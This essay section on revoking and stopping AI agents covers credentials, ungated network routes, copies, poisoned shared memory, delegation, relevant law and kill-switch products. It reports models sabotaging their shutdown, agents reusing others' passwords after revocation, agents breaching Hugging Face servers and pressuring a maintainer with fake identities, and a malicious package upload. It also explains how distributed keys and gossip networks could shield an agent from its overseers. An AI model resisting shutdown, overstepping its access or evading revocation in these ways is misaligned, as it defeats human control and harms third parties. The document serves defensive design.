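An agent combines a model, which produces text, with an ordinary program that carries out the actions specified in that text. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous systems, Perez (2026) points out that a model's output becomes an action only through that program. If a model writes about resisting its own shutdown, the text has no effect unless the program executes it. Revocation limits what the program can do, so it works without the model's cooperation. But it leaves open much of what people mean by "stopped".

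| Claim | What it takes to establish it | Does revocation provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateways refuse the agent's credential | Honest gateways that hold the order or require a fresh heartbeat | Yes, within 41 seconds |
| Its mediated actions stop | The same at every gateway it can reach, no other usable credential, and an account of work already past the check | Only with this further evidence |
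| Its process stops | Control of the machine it runs on | No |
| No copy runs elsewhere | Control of every place that could run one | No |
| Its past effects are undone | Backups, reversible payments and help from everyone affected | No |

Ending a process, revoking an agent's access, and repairing the damage it did can each happen without the others. In Deochake's tests, workers kept acting after their orchestrator's process had ended, and a revoked worker kept running although all its calls failed. Restoring files that an agent deleted would repair the damage but wouldn't show whether the agent is still active.

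The guarantees derived so far ensure, at most, that the agent's mediated actions stop. Even this requires the kind of certificate that Zhu and Wang propose for queued work, and the agent must have no other way to identify itself.

### Credentials in another name

Suppose agent 18 once read a configuration file that contained an engineer's password. After the agent is revoked, it logs in with that password. The engineer's access has not been revoked, so the gateway allows the action, even though every replica and gateway has worked as designed.

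OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on an attack by its own agents in July 2026, describes the agents using third parties' publicly exposed credentials. Revoking the agents' own credentials would not have revoked those.

The company should therefore record which secrets each agent could read, and replace all of them when it revokes the agent. It can reduce the number of secrets it has to replace by keeping keys in secure hardware that signs requests without revealing the key. Credentials from other companies remain a problem, because their issuers decide how quickly a revocation takes effect. The deleted Google keys that Leon tested kept working for minutes, so an agent that had copied one could still use it after the 41 seconds had passed.

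### Actions that pass no gateway

If agent 18's machine has an ordinary internet connection, the agent can post messages or use free services without presenting a company credential. Other routes are easier to overlook; for example, a database behind a gateway may also accept direct connections with an old administrator password.

The company can turn many of these into mediated actions by blocking all outgoing connections except those through a gateway. It can look for routes still outside the guarantee by revoking a dummy agent and having the agent test whether each of its tools, network addresses and stored passwords still works.

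The company can enforce this method only where it has control. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. When working with partners, the company can require signed receipts from their gateways by contract. On the open internet, it can only close its own exits and ask others to do the same.

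### Processes and copies

Asking an agent to shut down is unreliable. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The scenarios were artificial and the models date from 2025. In a benchmark of more ordinary situations, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time, which is still far too often for a safety control to depend on the agent's consent.

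The operator therefore has to end the process from outside, through the operating system or the hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions an NVIDIA platform that can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs. If the agent is running on somebody else's machine, only that machine's owner can end the process this way.

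The advantage of revocation over killing processes is that the operator doesn't have to find every copy of an agent first. If ten copies of agent 18 use its credential, one revocation order makes the gateways refuse all ten. The order doesn't stop a copy from using other credentials or acting where no gateway checks.

Such a copy still needs a model. An agent that uses a commercial model over the internet may consist of little more than a program, instructions, its stored notes and a key to the model service. The provider can refuse that key, so access to the model is itself a mediated action. However, many capable models have weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone can download, and a copy that runs on these doesn't depend on a provider. Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026 suggesting that models may be able to replicate themselves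 without access to a data centre.

No search can prove that no copies exist. The company can prevent some copying by keeping keys in hardware and limiting how much data leaves each machine, but after an incident it should report where it looked and what it found, rather than claim that no copies remain.

### Old instructions in shared memory

Agents often share a memory, a store of notes from earlier work that any of them can search. Suppose agent 18 wrote that outside vendors may receive customer records. The company revokes agent 18, but the note remains. A week later, agent 42 finds it and exports the records. The gateways correctly allow this, because agent 42's own authority is valid.

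In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether memory systems keep returning a rule after marking it as revoked, which is a closely related problem. They loaded five systems with an old rule and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. One of nine language models received the results and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The nine scenarios included exporting personal data, deleting backups and making an oversized transfer.

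Two of the systems, Graphiti and mem0, returned the revoked rule in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Graphiti did this by default, but mem0 did it only after the researchers switched off a filter that normally hides expired records. Across these two systems, the agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials.

| Protection | Trials with the unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
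| An instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| A check on the action the agent has chosen | 18.1% |
| A filter that withholds revoked records | 0% |

The instruction helped so little because the text the models received did not show which rule was out of date. A newer, more capable model would receive the same pair of unlabelled rules, so it is not an obvious remedy. The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and did not follow the models' capability. Shen and colleagues suggest that the revoked rules came first in the search results because they tended to use more absolute wording, which the search method ranks higher.

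The filter works only if somebody has marked the old rule as revoked. When the systems had to work out from plain text that one rule replaced another, mem0, langmem and cognee recorded no revocations in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded the revocation in four scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep does not pass the mark on to the application, so the application can't filter by it.

These were outdated policies, but a revoked agent may leave behind something worse. In both cases, the company should run a check whenever an agent reads from memory, as it would at a gateway. Each note should name the agent that wrote it, and the store should withhold a revoked agent's notes until a person has reviewed them. Checking a note's signature is not enough, because agent 18 was authorized to sign it in March.

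### People and agents who act on its behalf

Agent 18 can also ask other agents to act for it. If it persuades agent 42 to delete a directory, agent 42 does so under its own authority. Agent 18 delegated nothing, so the delegation graph contains no link between the two, and even a perfect calculation of who should lose access would not include agent 42.

Agents can target people too. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026, agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. They created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, according to *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026).

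The institute could have withdrawn the agents' access to the models and the network, and the website that hosted the project could have suspended the accounts. But the maintainer held the permission to accept code, and no revocation aimed at the agents could have affected it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused and that the institute found no resulting harm. If the maintainer had agreed, the code would have entered the project on the maintainer's legitimate authority and stayed there even after the agents' access was revoked.

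A revocation should therefore include a message telling the people and agents that recently dealt with agent 18 to disregard its pending requests. Gateways can help by requiring a second person to approve the most dangerous actions, no matter who requests them.

### Two ends of the Hugging Face attack

The July incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

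Hugging Face and other platforms could each revoke the credentials for their own systems, but only OpenAI could take away the agents' model. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that when OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked, it learned that they already had been.

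A gateway can thus refuse an agent without knowing who runs it, but ending the process requires finding the operator. Until the process ends, an agent locked out of one target can try another. OpenAI later deactivated the model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*.

Neither of these measures repairs a server. An agent with full control of a machine could have left a program there that needs no credential, so the owner has to rebuild the machine or show that nothing remains. Software that others have already installed is even harder to recall. In an assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. PyPI's administrators can block an account and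 remove a package, but that does not delete copies people have already installed.

### Forty-one seconds against two and a half days

An agent making four calls a second, roughly the combined pace of Deochake's five workers, could make 164 calls in 41 seconds. If all 200 of the company's agents misbehaved at once, each at that pace, they could make 32,800 calls before expiry stopped them.

The attack on Hugging Face was much slower on average. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions spanning roughly two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. At that rate, about three actions would fit into a 41-second window, though the pace was surely uneven, so some windows would have contained more.

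If the company faced an attack at that average rate, shortening its exposure window from 41 seconds to 13 would prevent about two actions, but noticing the attack a day earlier would prevent about 7,000. OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by Axios, says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Once a window is under a minute, money is probably better spent on monitoring than on shortening it further.

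That comparison is based on the number of actions, but a single action can delete a database. A short window limits how many harmful actions an agent can complete, but not how much harm each one does. For irreversible actions, the company still needs spending limits, delays and human approval, which work before anyone notices a problem.

Noticing a problem also doesn't help unless somebody decides to act. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. The incidents come from a public database rather than a random sample, so the true share may differ. Where a stop would have been possible, agents and physical machines mostly lacked a technical way to carry it out, while in cases of harmful information, usually nobody had clear authority to intervene.

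In the example deployment, the replicas can pause agent 18 before anyone decides whether to revoke it. When monitoring raises an alarm, they can stop signing the agent's heartbeats and resume if a person finds nothing wrong. As with a revocation, the pause takes effect once three honest replicas take part. Agent 18 then loses access within 41 seconds. Because the company can't cancel a revocation order, an automatic pause is reasonable on weaker evidence than a revocation, provided the company limits how many agents one source of alarms can pause.

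### When the agent's side holds the keys

All the methods described so far assume that the defenders control the distributed system. The same mathematics protects an agent from its operator or the authorities if the agent or its backers hold the keys.

Suppose an agent's backers keep its money in an account where any three of seven keys can authorise a payment, and hold each key in a different country. Investigators who want to freeze the account must seize at least five keys, because any three left could still authorise a payment. The same protection lets three replicas sign a revocation order when the other four do not respond. Gossip can also work against the authorities. If 1,000 copies of an agent pass messages to one another at random, taking 300 offline still leaves nearly all the others in contact.

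So far, agents that coordinated without permission have used simpler arrangements than gossip networks. Perez reports that about 1,200 agents in the OpenAI test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. A single board gives operators one place to intervene, which a gossip network would not.

This is a serious objection to treating decentralisation as a safety measure in itself. Distributing the keys makes it harder for a minority of key holders to impose a decision, whether they are thieves, a court or the agent's owner. It helps stop an agent only if the people who should be able to stop it hold enough of the keys.

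For the example company, this means no agent may control the replicas, even indirectly. That rule is easy to break by accident, because agents now write and deploy much of the software that companies run. If agent 18 can change the program that all seven replicas install, the authority in effect has a single key, held by agent 18. The company should either deny agents access to the replicas' code, build system and update server, or have people approve each change.

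An attacker can also use a stop mechanism that works perfectly. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger posing as its owner told it to. The signatures on revocation orders prevent this particular mistake, unless the attacker has captured three replicas.

Governments can use a stop mechanism in ways that its builders dispute. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore them until 1 July. Anthropic contested the reasons for the order. Whatever the order's merits, the episode also shows that a control that cannot distinguish between users cuts off people it was not meant to affect. The company's revocation orders name individual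 agents and links, which makes a narrower response possible.

Dependence on AI agents can make a stop unusable even when no one has seized control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) raises the possibility, without forecasting it, that institutions will delegate so much to AI that people lose any realistic way to take back control. On a smaller scale, a company that can't process orders without its agents will hesitate to stop them. It should practise working without them long enough to learn what a revocation would disrupt.

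### What the law requires

Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from several countries and found only seven with binding requirements for stopping a system. Perez argues that "a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere", and proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where it can be halted.

These sites match some of the five claims. Revoking an agent's identity and authorisations makes gateways refuse it, and withdrawing its permissions or tools ends its mediated actions. Controls in the computing hardware can end the process, but they could rule out copies only if they covered all the hardware on which a copy might run. Perez therefore also proposes measures to contain and repair harm when a stop fails, and emergency powers over computing infrastructure.

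Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Another article requires organisations using such a system to suspend it when they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Perez objects that the Act does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may resume.

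Revocation doesn't guarantee a "safe state". If gateways start refusing agent 18 after it has taken money from one account but before it has credited another, the halt itself causes harm. The payment system has to treat the two steps as one transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not become law, would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. After certain incidents, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying the order.

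The bill's evidence requirements are sensible. The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department would then have to verify this by an audit, an inspection or other technical means. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, which investigators would need afterwards.

The bill covers less than its title suggests. An order can follow only after the department determines that an incident has occurred, and incidents during structured testing don't count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The powers also apply only to the company's own service, so they would not stop a copy that someone else runs from downloaded weights. But shutting down a widely used model would stop every agent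 that depends on it, including those in good standing, so the bill tells the department to consider milder steps and backup systems.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January. If that fails, someone will have to introduce it again in the new Congress, where Lieu will be part of the House leadership.

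### Authority that outlasts the credential

A supplier may still be able to hold the company to a deal that agent 18 makes after being revoked. Suppose agent 18 has ordered computing time by email every Monday for a year. The company revokes it on Sunday but doesn't tell the supplier. No gateway checks the agent's email, so on Monday the supplier receives another order from the same address.

Under the common law of agency, which governs people who act for others, ending someone's authority does not by itself end their apparent authority. The employer can remain bound by that person's actions as long as those dealing with them reasonably believe the authority continues. Courts have not settled how far this applies to AI agents, which are not legal persons, but a company should not expect to avoid liability by blaming its software. Blycha and colleagues note that a Canadian tribunal rejected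 Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Blycha and colleagues also argue that today's technical protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not the legal authority under which it acted. The company can narrow this gap by agreeing in its contracts with suppliers that an order binds the company only if it comes with a fresh heartbeat. As soon as the company signs the revocation, it can also notify every supplier that agent 18 has dealt with. This notice matters even if all 1,000 gateways have already sent receipts, because suppliers don't see those receipts.

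### One product called a kill switch

Products also use the language of stopping. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike launched a feature named AI Kill Switch. CrowdStrike (2026) describes it as providing "quick control over AI model access" and laying "the foundation for coordinated agent containment". *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026) quotes a company executive who put it more strongly to CNBC: "You either kill the AI and the agent, or you don't". The article also reports that a person has to decide when to cut an agent off and when to restore it.

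The more modest description fits CrowdStrike's product better, because the switch leaves the agent's code in place and uses a gateway to block its access to AI models. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that controls over devices, cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers were still in development at launch.

Blocking an agent's access to its model is useful because an agent that can't reach a model can't choose new actions. But blocking doesn't withdraw the agent's credentials or cancel work it has already queued, and it has no effect on an agent that reaches a model by another route. A buyer should ask the vendor to demonstrate the switch on an agent with a queued job, a second credential and a local model, and then check which of the three still works.
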